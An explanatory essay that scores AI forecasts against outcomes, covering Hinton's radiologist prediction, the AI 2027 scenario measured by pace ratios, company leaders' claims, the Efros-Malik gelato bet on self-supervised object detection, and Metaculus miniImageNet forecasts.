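In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But the passage qualifies Simon's economic forecast more than his technical claim, which was still badly wrong by 1980.

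Another well-known failed prediction may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were made up or taken out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald.

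A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what researchers believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. The median respondent therefore expected it between 1992 and 2022. Most early publications about AI gave no forecast of this kind, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write one.

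Later collections have their own selection problems. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from only three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews. Contractors for a single institute had assembled the collection and may have found mainly forecasts that people in their own circle were reading.

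In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, using data supplied by researchers at the same institute. They reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, with 34 per cent of experts and 39 per cent of non-experts choosing a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen earlier predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

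The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column used to identify experts seems to have recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by type of predictor, the share falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 per cent for researchers working on general AI, 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else.

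The groups differed, but the first three still favoured dates in that range. In 1959, for example, the statistician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he chose 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he chose about 1994, 24 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys of researchers showed some of the same pattern.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". His reason, as quoted in The New Republic, was that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He called this "completely obvious" but added, "It might be 10 years".

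People who repeat the prediction don't always include that last remark. *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the prediction as a claim that AI would do everything radiologists can do within five years. Hinton is partly responsible for this reading. He later told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

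The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak, separates his prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict how well machines would read scans, but whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists also depended on regulation, insurance and radiologists' other work. Reading scans takes up only about a third of their time.

The advice was bad. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025. Gans puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $571,000.

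Whether Hinton's prediction failed depends on how many conditions and kinds of image a machine has to handle. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the model CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. If one condition is enough, Hinton was right within about a year. But CheXNet and most of its successors each looked for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to get through a day's work.

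A much broader result came in September 2026, about ten years after the remark. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that researchers at Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou published a single model, DAMO RADAR, that recognises 146 conditions in 18 organs on abdominal CT scans. In nearly 40,000 real examinations its average AUC was 0.913, which means that, on average, it scores a patient with a condition higher than one without it about 91 per cent of the time.

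The researchers also had the model and 26 radiologists read the scans of 300 patients. On average, the model did better than all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones. The test measured only image reading, whereas in ordinary practice radiologists can usually also consult a patient's history and laboratory results.

Five years was therefore much too early for anything beyond narrow tests, while ten was about right for abdominal CT. Hinton judged his forecast more harshly, saying his timeline was off by a factor of about three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* That would move the date to around 2031.

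AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could now replace "a great deal of radiologists". The article disputes this and adds that roughly half of American radiologists already use AI. Even if Katz is right, hospitals didn't need fewer radiologists when the people Hinton was advising would have started work.

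### The pace ratio and AI 2027

Calling a prediction false treats a result that came a month late like one that came thirty years late. The pace ratio keeps the difference:

pace ratio = actual progress / predicted progress

The ratio is actual progress divided by predicted progress over the same period. A ratio of 1 means that progress matched the prediction, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast as predicted. A milestone has either arrived or not, so its ratio is the predicted waiting time divided by the actual one.

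The measure comes from the grading of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The scenario follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain from mid-2025. AI automates all coding and then, during 2027, becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every intellectual task. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own group's predictions for the first nine months.

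For SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, they had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5. The pace ratio is

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

This ratio is sensitive to small changes in the score because the predicted gain is small. Five more solved problems would have raised the score by one percentage point and the ratio to 0.27.

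| Prediction | Predicted | Actual | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the chess champion (1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 0.25 |
| AI reads abdominal scans better than most radiologists (2016) | 5 years | about 10 years | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 13 points | 2.5 points | 0.19 |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | 2 months | 6 months | 0.33 |

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, exceeding the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. Whether METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that models can complete, grew as fast as predicted depends on which of the forecasters' curves is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

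#### Two ways to take the average

Lifland and Kokotajlo's main figure for progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They averaged within each category of prediction and then across the categories. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent.

The difference arises because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the seven computing predictions all had a ratio of 0.95, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, all had a ratio of 0.58.

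Over single predictions: (7 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.58) / 15 ≈ 0.75

Over categories: (0.95 + 4 × 0.58) / 5 ≈ 0.65

Computing power makes up nearly half of the first average and a fifth of the second. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the second because they are most uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, which they can observe directly. That reason is sensible, and the second average is also less favorable to them. A different set of categories could still have changed the result.

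In a preliminary update in July 2026, based on newer data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75 per cent. In October Todd cited a range of 70 to 90 per cent and considered the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. By then revenue was well ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

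A pace ratio can also be used to stretch the rest of a timetable. In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. Dividing these figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches Lifland and Kokotajlo's calculation. Dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

This assumes that the ratio stays constant, which they don't expect. To allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they moved the range based on 65 per cent to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A ratio measured on revenue and coding tests over nine months is also weak evidence about a process that nobody has observed.

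#### The most likely year

*AI 2027* described the most likely year, not the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event no chance before 2027, a 20 per cent chance in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 in 2029, 10 in 2030, and less in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50 per cent. There is an 80 per cent chance that the event will come after 2027.

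Forecasts of when a distant technology will arrive often have a long tail of late dates, since it can't arrive before today but could take many decades. Someone who writes a scenario around the most likely year should therefore expect events to happen later than in the scenario. Progress at 65 or 75 per cent of the scenario's pace doesn't show that its writers were biased towards early dates.

The narrative form of AI 2027 makes the scenario hard to fault, because a story has no probabilities to compare with how often events occurred. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. These medians are the dates to use when checking their calibration.

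They also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some had been easy to make, and they acknowledged that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. Others were wrong in ways that a pace ratio can't express. They had imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but they estimated that the actual gap between the leading American companies was at most two months.

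### Predictions about technology and about politics

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, alone in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed its claims and found that the technical ones mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

A year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo predicted that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then agents. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which was close to the actual figure. He also expected 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant.

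He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that shifted people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that the propaganda was less widespread than he had feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion. *AI 2027* makes a similar mistake in having China bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing in December.

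Nardo's explanation is that technical forecasters can extend a steady trend in computing power or test scores, while politics has no comparable trend. That fits these two scenarios, but Kokotajlo worked on both, so they aren't independent evidence for it. There's also a selection effect, because people still read *What 2026 Looks Like* for how much of it came true, whereas they remember Simon's chess prediction for being wrong. If many others wrote scenarios in 2021 and readers forgot the bad ones, the one they still read would look good even if luck had played a large part.

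*AI 2027* has an advantage here because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be. So was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level general AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

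### A yearly list with its own grades

The simplest protection against selective memory is to publish a list of forecasts and later grade every one. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, found his forecasts for 2017 much easier to score than those for 2016 because he had put most of the 2017 ones in a single blog post. Ambiguities remained, such as what he had meant by "impressive" progress.

Since 2018, each edition of the annual State of AI Report (2026) has made up to ten predictions for the following twelve months, which the next edition grades. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partly right predictions get half credit.

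Of the ten predictions made in 2025, the most recent batch, two were right and five were partly right. The score is therefore 20 per cent, or 45 per cent if the partly right predictions get half credit. The report's writers award these grades themselves, and they advise readers to treat the partial ones with suspicion. They publish a reason for every grade so that others can dispute it.

It's hard to say whether 57 per cent is good. The writers argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because they choose unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Their record is excellent if such events happen one time in ten, but ordinary if they often choose things that are already under way. They give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

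The results by topic, up to the 2024 edition, partly support Nardo. With half credit for partial hits, the predictions scored 63 per cent on research and 75 per cent on company behaviour, but only 38 per cent each on geopolitics and investment. Those two topics had only four predictions each, and policy predictions scored 67 per cent, so the writers weren't bad at predicting politics in general. They did worst at predicting deals and government action within twelve months.

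Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Graded by pace ratio, the prediction would look sound but mistimed. The writers reject this defence of their own work because they think a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

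### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies see unreleased systems before outsiders do, and they gain investment and attention from predicting fast progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve.

The first deadline passed in September 2025, and the dispute since then has been about whose code he meant. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an unsigned and hostile scorecard, complains that the prediction "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" after the deadline. The result can differ greatly depending on whether the prediction covers all code or only Anthropic's. For example, if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code at companies that produce 2 per cent of the world's software, and 30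 per cent everywhere else, its overall share would be about 31 per cent.

Amodei's prediction was almost certainly wrong for software as a whole by the date he gave. In early September 2025 Anthropic reported that use of its coding agent, Claude Code, had grown more than tenfold in three months, so most of that adoption was recent. The prediction may have been about right for Anthropic alone, but Amodei did not limit it to Anthropic, and outsiders would have to rely on the company's own count to check.

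The share of code written by AI also overstates how much faster programmers work. If writing code were a programmer's whole job and AI did 90 per cent of it without taking any of the programmer's time, the programmer would be ten times as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that when Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more precise prediction that year. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents, and said he didn't "mean autocomplete". He specified the project and a threshold of one half, so Meta could check the prediction, although an outsider couldn't.

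The best-known failed predictions are about general AI. According to Intelligibberish, Elon Musk has predicted human-level general AI "within the next year" several years in a row. But Todd found company leaders only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead happened in six to 18 months, a pace ratio between 1 and about 0.33.

Both descriptions can be true. Suppose someone says "within a year" every January for five years, and the event arrives at the end of the fifth. The pace ratios of the five predictions are 0.2, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1. The first four predictions were false, but three of the five are within Todd's range. A company that cut its staff because of the third prediction would have made a serious mistake by acting two years early, but an error of two years hardly matters to someone planning over decades.

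Todd's rule still needs some caution because, like the AI Digest survey, it covers a period of fast progress, which makes optimists look more accurate. It is also of little use for longer horizons. If leaders are usually late by up to a year, something they predict for two years ahead might arrive one year late, but if they are usually late by a factor of up to three, it might arrive four years late. A pace ratio cannot be calculated for Musk's forecasts of general AI until people agree that it has arrived.

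Todd also cites a correct forecast that critics of company leaders seldom mention. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming breakthroughs in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

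## Forecasts about learning from images with few or no labels

A few forecasts about computer vision had much more exact terms than the predictions in speeches and scenarios. In September 2014, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, promised to buy his colleague Alexei Efros a gelato if a particular result arrived within a year. Starting in late 2020, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best scores on two image benchmarks as of fixed dates. Exact terms made these forecasts easier to check, but people can still disagree about when the bet's condition was met and why some Metaculus forecasts missed.

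### The gelato bet

*“The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!” (almost) 10 Years Later* (Efros, 2023) gives the full wording. A method had to exist by 23 September 2015 that could "match or beat the performance of R-CNN on Pascal VOC detection" without using extra human annotations, such as the labels in ImageNet, for pretraining. R-CNN was then a new program for finding objects in photographs, and Pascal VOC was the standard benchmark for it.

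The wording includes what Malik would owe if he lost (two scoops, one chocolate and one vanilla) but not what Efros would owe. Accepting even stakes would have implied that Efros gave the result at least a 50 per cent chance. With nothing to lose, he could sensibly have accepted at any chance above zero. Because his stake is unknown, the bet gives no probability to score.

Efros made the bet because R-CNN's success had surprised him. Its developers had pretrained it on ImageNet, which helped a great deal even though ImageNet's labels were very different from those in Pascal VOC. He wondered whether the labels had helped or only the extra pictures. If only the pictures had helped, a program should be able to learn as much from them without the labels.

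### How R-CNN works and what its score means

An object detector has to find every object of certain kinds in a photograph and draw a box around each one. The Pascal VOC dataset covers 20 kinds, including birds, bottles and sofas. Its 2007 edition has 5,011 labelled images for training, which is very few for a large neural network.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue, Darrell and Malik, 2013) describes R-CNN, a program that detects objects in photographs. The program picks out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object and warps each to a square of 227 by 227 pixels. A neural network turns each square into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a separate small classifier for each kind of object scores the list. The program then discards any region that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one.

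Girshick and colleagues first trained the neural network to classify 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on the Pascal VOC images. Until then, the usual remedy for a shortage of labels had been unsupervised pretraining. They presented the success of *supervised* pretraining as one of their main contributions, so Efros was betting on a return to the older, unsupervised method.

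To score a detector, the benchmark compares each predicted box with the box a person drew:

overlap score = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

Suppose the true box is a square 100 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap score is 0.67. The usual Pascal VOC rule requires at least 0.5, so the box counts as correct, but it would count as a mistake under a stricter rule that requires 0.75.

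The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and the benchmark ranks the boxes by that score. In simplified form, the benchmark goes down the ranking, calculates the share of boxes so far that are correct each time it reaches a correct one, and then averages those shares over all the objects. If there are two dogs to find and the top three boxes are right, wrong and right, the average is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 83 per cent. A dog the detector misses adds a zero to the average. The final score, mean average precision, is the average over the 20 kinds of object.

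R-CNN scored 54.2 per cent on the 2007 edition, or 58.5 with an extra step that adjusts the position of the boxes. A later version of the paper adds results with a deeper network called VGG, which scored 62.2 without that step and 66.0 with it. The bet's terms did not specify which of these four results a rival had to match, and the lowest and highest are almost 12 points apart.

### The position at the deadline

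Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) made the closest thing to an official attempt in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They cut two patches out of a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second had occupied relative to the first. A patch showing a cat's ear probably came from above one showing its chin, so a network that has learned something about cats should do better at the task.

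The network could also find the answer without learning anything about objects. Doersch and colleagues left a gap between patches and shifted each by a few random pixels to stop the network from matching lines that ran from one patch into the next. They then found that it was using colour fringes to tell where in the photograph a patch had been. Camera lenses bend colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves faint fringes that grow towards the edges of a picture. Removing some of the colour information solved this. The trained network chose the right position 38 per cent of the time, about as often as people did, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

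The pretrained network scored 46.3 per cent on Pascal VOC when used in R-CNN and fine-tuned. On the same benchmark, R-CNN scored 40.7 without pretraining and 54.2 when pretrained with ImageNet labels. A preliminary run with the deeper VGG network reached 53.0, which was 1.2 points below the original ImageNet-pretrained R-CNN but far below R-CNN's results with VGG.

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos* (2015) reports a similar result using video, another source of unlabelled training data. The method used 1.5 million pairs of video patches, and one network scored 46.2 per cent on the 2012 edition of Pascal VOC, where R-CNN had scored 53.3.

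Efros said in his 2023 talk, "Of course, I lost the bet." He added that the first four self-supervised papers appeared at the 2015 International Conference on Computer Vision, so the research he was betting on had at least started.

The 2015 scores also give a partial answer to his original question about labels and pictures. One can calculate how much of the benefit of labelled pretraining remained without the labels:

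(46.3 − 40.7) / (54.2 − 40.7) = 5.6 / 13.5 ≈ 41 per cent

So the labels seemed to matter more than the pictures, at least with this method. Even the 41 per cent may partly reflect human effort, because people had chosen ImageNet's photographs to show particular objects. When Doersch and colleagues used two million randomly selected Flickr photographs instead, the score fell from 46.3 to 44.2, still well above the score without pretraining.

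In a university lecture, *“Unsupervised” Self Supervised Deep Learning*, Hays quotes the bet with "ImageNet" as the example of forbidden annotations, rather than Efros's "ImageNet labels". A strict judge with only Hays's version might have ruled out ImageNet's photographs too, although Efros clearly meant the labels.

### How the gap closed

Soon after the deadline, a revised version of *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, apparently from January 2016, reported a score of 61.7 per cent with the VGG network, 7.5 points above R-CNN's original score. The paper's acknowledgements thank Malik "for putting gelato on the line".

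The score had risen because of a new way to rescale the network's weights before fine-tuning and the use of Fast R-CNN, a quicker successor to R-CNN. Both changes also helped networks pretrained with labels. A VGG network pretrained with ImageNet labels scored 68.6 under nearly the same conditions, so the label-free network was still about seven points behind. VGG scored 42.4 without any real pretraining, so label-free pretraining now gave 74 per cent of the benefit of labels, up from 41. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the label-free network, because it had to relearn some layers that the other network kept from pretraining.

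In *Transitive Invariance for Self-supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Wang, He and Gupta (2017) narrowed the gap to about four points. Their network scored 63.2 per cent on VOC 2007, compared with 67.3 for the same network trained with ImageNet labels. They tracked moving objects through 100,000 unlabelled videos to get several views of each, and used the patch-position network to find different objects that looked alike. If car A resembles car B, and the video also shows car B from behind, the network learns to treat car A and the rear view of car B as similar, without a label for either.

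On COCO, a larger detection benchmark, self-supervised pretraining came even closer to pretraining with ImageNet labels, scoring 23.5 against 24.4. Wang and colleagues called this "surprisingly close", but it turned out to be weak evidence for self-supervised learning, because a detector can do nearly as well on COCO with no pretraining at all. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), published the following year, showed that COCO has enough labelled images for this. After long training, a VGG network that started from random values reached 35.2 on COCO, against 35.6 for one pretrained with ImageNet labels.

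Pascal VOC is a better test because it is small. The same paper found that a detector without pretraining reached 77.6 per cent there, while one pretrained with ImageNet labels reached 82.7. Much longer training did not close the gap.

Progress on Pascal VOC was not steady. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) reports a score of 65.4 per cent for a label-free ResNet-50, a more modern network. This was the highest label-free result the paper lists, but ResNet-50 with ImageNet labels scored 76.2. The label-free record had risen by about two points, while the gap between results with and without labels had grown from 4 points to 11.

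In 2019 Goyal and colleagues wrote that the hope behind the gelato bet "remains unfulfilled", although their own jigsaw method scored 69.2 per cent on VOC 2007 detection, close to the 70.5 per cent reached with labels. Their standard was broader than detection and included a test in which they kept the pretrained networks fixed and used them only to name the objects in Pascal VOC images. On that test, the best network pretrained without labels scored 71.9 per cent, and the one pretrained with labels scored 88.0.

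Their detection result also depended on having more pictures. The jigsaw network had learned from 14 million ImageNet photographs, and the one trained with labels from 1.28 million. When both used 1.28 million, the jigsaw network scored 61.4, nine points behind the network trained with labels. Unlabelled pictures are easy to collect, so using more of them is a fair advantage in practice. But the detection result does not show that a network can learn as much from each picture without its label.

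MoCo, published in November 2019, overtook labelled pretraining. Its network learns to match two altered crops of the same photograph and to tell them apart from crops of other photographs. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* compares it on Pascal VOC with the same network pretrained on labelled images. With one common type of detector, MoCo led by up to 0.9 points under the usual overlap rule and by up to 4.9 under the stricter rule of 0.75. With another type, MoCo only matched the labelled network when both learned from ImageNet, and moved ahead only after learning from a billion Instagram pictures.

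*Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reports another win at about the same time, by 76.6 per cent to 74.7 per cent. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the best network design separately for each method.

| Label-free method | Network | Without labels | With labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch positions, 2015 | AlexNet type | 46.3 | 54.2 | 7.9 |
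| Patch positions, revised | VGG | 61.7 | 68.6 | 6.9 |
| Video and look-alikes, 2017 | VGG | 63.2 | 67.3 | 4.1 |
| Instance discrimination, 2018 | ResNet-50 | 65.4 | 76.2 | 10.8 |
| Jigsaw with 14 million pictures, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 1.3 |
| Contrastive predictive coding, 2019 | Different for each | 76.6 | 74.7 | −1.9 |

The gaps between scores in the table are more informative than the scores themselves, which depend heavily on the set-up. ResNet-50 trained with labels, for example, scores 76.2 in one set-up and 70.5 in another. Goyal and colleagues found that slightly longer training alone raised one of their labelled results from 71.4 to 75.8. A label-free method can therefore seem to catch up if researchers compare it with an undertrained labelled network. Goyal and colleagues avoided this by using the same training schedule for both.

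### When the bet came true

Efros lost under any reasonable reading of the terms, but the answer to how badly he lost ranges from four months to four years.

The date when a method beat R-CNN depends on which R-CNN score is used. In early 2016, the revised patch-position result beat both the original score of 54.2 per cent and the 58.5 that R-CNN reached with adjusted boxes. It fell half a point short of the 62.2 that R-CNN reached with VGG, a score that Wang and colleagues passed in 2017. Goyal and colleagues passed R-CNN's highest score, 66.0, in 2019, though someone else may have done so earlier.

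Better detectors and networks can reach a fixed target without any improvement in label-free learning. The patch-position method scored 51.1 with the rescaled weights, Fast R-CNN and the older, smaller network, which would still have lost the bet. It reached the target when VGG replaced that network.

The score of the same network trained with labels is a fairer target for the question Efros had in mind. By that standard, the bet's prediction came true with MoCo in November 2019, more than four years late.

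The wording forbids extra annotations but doesn't require self-supervised learning, so a detector with no pretraining would also qualify. In *DSOD*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained such a detector only on labelled detection images. It outperformed SSD, a leading detector pretrained on ImageNet labels, on Pascal VOC and COCO with half as many parameters. They described it as the first detector trained from scratch to reach state-of-the-art performance.

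DSOD meets the forecast's terms if they are read literally, though this may depend on which labels count as "extra". For its tests on VOC 2007, it also trained on labels from VOC 2012, which R-CNN had not used there. DSOD doesn't learn from unlabelled images, so its result isn't evidence about whether images can replace labels. Its advantage came from a network design in which the training signal reaches the early layers more directly.

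| What the method had to match | Reached | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|
| R-CNN's original score | Early 2016 | 0.75 |
| Leading detectors with labelled pretraining, by any method without extra labels | August 2017 | 0.35 |
| The same network with labelled pretraining | November 2019 | 0.19 |

The pace ratios are based on a predicted wait of one year. Efros looks nearly right in the top row and badly over-optimistic in the bottom one. The top row follows the wording most closely, but the bottom row is better evidence about his forecast because he wanted to know whether the labels were necessary.

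### Detection after 2019

Later methods extended the lead. *Aligning Pretraining for Detection via Object-Level Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes SoCo, which scored 6.2 points higher than labelled pretraining on Pascal VOC. SoCo's score of 59.7 is a bigger improvement on R-CNN's 54.2 than it looks, because it's on a harder scale that averages over several overlap rules, including very strict ones.

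Label-free methods tend to do best under strict scoring rules. *Deeply Unsupervised Patch Re-Identification for Pre-training Object Detectors* (2021) reported that most of them beat labelled pretraining when predicted and true boxes had to overlap by 0.75. A likely reason is that a network can learn to label a photograph "dog" without locating the dog precisely, which a detector must do. This fits the COCO results in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, where detectors without pretraining beat those pretrained on ImageNet labels by about a point under the strict rule. Part of the advantage of label-free pretraining on detection may therefore come from a weakness of ImageNet labels for this task.

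Efros also questions how free of human guidance these methods are. In methods like MoCo, people decide how to alter the pictures, for example by cropping them or shifting their colours, and the network learns to ignore those changes. Efros calls this choice "itself supervision". It's a reasonable point, but a few decisions by one research team take far less work than a million labels, and the bet was about annotations.

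By 2023 he considered masked autoencoders the best approach, though he thought they didn't seem to improve much with scale. These networks learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, much as language models learn by predicting hidden words. His group was training a different kind of model on 1.68 billion images, some of which people had labeled. He told the audience that the field was "still at the beginning of the journey".

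Scale did help two years later. In August 2025 Meta released DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Meta reported that detectors built on it could match or beat the best specialised systems even when the pretrained network stayed fixed. The detectors still needed labelled boxes for training, as R-CNN had. But a good detector no longer has to start from a labelled collection like ImageNet, a requirement Efros doubted in 2014.

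DINOv3's main rivals in 2025 and 2026 learn from web images and their accompanying text. It isn't obvious whether that text would count as "human annotations", because people wrote it, but not to train a vision system. Anyone repeating the bet today would have to settle that in the terms.

### One-shot accuracy on miniImageNet

Pretraining without labels is a different problem from learning a new category from very few labels. Goyal and colleagues tested both, and their label-free networks did worst when labels were scarce. On a benchmark of places such as kitchens and beaches, the best label-free network was about 20 points behind a network pretrained with labels when all the benchmark's labels were available, and 30 points behind with one labelled picture per category. The network pretrained with labels had a large advantage in this test because it had already trained on labels for those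 same categories.

The Metaculus forecasts are about miniImageNet, a benchmark for learning from few labels. It is a small selection of ImageNet categories, which researchers divide into training and test categories. In the usual one-shot test, a program gets one labelled picture from each of five new categories and must sort more pictures into those five. Random guessing would get 20 per cent right. The program can first train on thousands of labelled pictures from the training categories, so a high score doesn't mean it has learned without labels.

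In its AI progress tournament, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best one-shot score as of June 2021, then asked nearly identical questions about January 2022, February 2023 and December 2024. For the first two dates, it also asked about accuracy on the full ImageNet benchmark, where a program has to choose the right label from 1,000.

| Benchmark and date | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
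|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, June 2021 | 84.3% | 84.8% | −0.5 |
| miniImageNet, January 2022 | 84.7% | 84.8% | −0.1 |
| miniImageNet, February 2023 | 89.3% | 86.1% | +3.2 |
| miniImageNet, December 2024 | 88.1% | 86.1% | +2.0 |
| ImageNet, June 2021 | 86.6% | 86.8% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet, January 2022 | 87.0% | 88.3% | −1.3 |

The forecasts for 2021 and January 2022 were very good, but those for the two later dates were clearly too high. They missed by two or three points, which is a large error when accuracy is already near 85 per cent. A rise from 84.8 per cent to the expected 89.3 would have removed 30 per cent of the remaining mistakes, whereas the actual rise to 86.1 removed 9 per cent.

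The December 2024 forecast was not badly calibrated. Forecasters put a quarter of their probability below 86.6, and the result was just under that. But their distribution was much less useful than those for the two earlier questions. It earned 0.3 on Metaculus' baseline score, which gives zero to an even spread over the permitted range, compared with about 11 for each of the earlier two.

Part of the difference comes from how far ahead people were forecasting. Forecasting closed four months ahead for the June 2021 question, ten months ahead for the January 2022 question, and 21 months ahead, in March 2023, for the December 2024 question. By March 2023 forecasters could have known the February 2023 result, and a forecast of no change from it would have been exactly right.

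### Why the later forecasts were too high

The ImageNet results are evidence against the simplest explanation, a general slowdown in image classification, at least for the early part of the period. Between June 2021 and January 2022, the ImageNet record rose by 1.5 points, faster than forecasters expected, while the miniImageNet record did not move. But the two resolved ImageNet questions end in January 2022, so they can't rule out a later slowdown.

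The rule on extra data is a better explanation. The February 2023 question counts only models "not trained on extra data", which excludes a network that has learned from pictures outside the benchmark. This exclusion mattered more as pretraining improved. In 2022 a method called P>M>F scored about 95 per cent on the one-shot test. It started from DINO (a predecessor of DINOv3), which had learned from all of ImageNet without labels.

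The rule excludes such results for a good reason. miniImageNet comes from ImageNet, so DINO had already been trained on unlabelled pictures from the supposedly new categories. A score of 95 per cent is therefore not a fair measure of how well a program learns unfamiliar categories. But it shows that the best score depended much more on the rule than on any slowdown. Forecasters expected 89.3 per cent, which was 3 points too high with the rule and would have been about 6 points too low without it.

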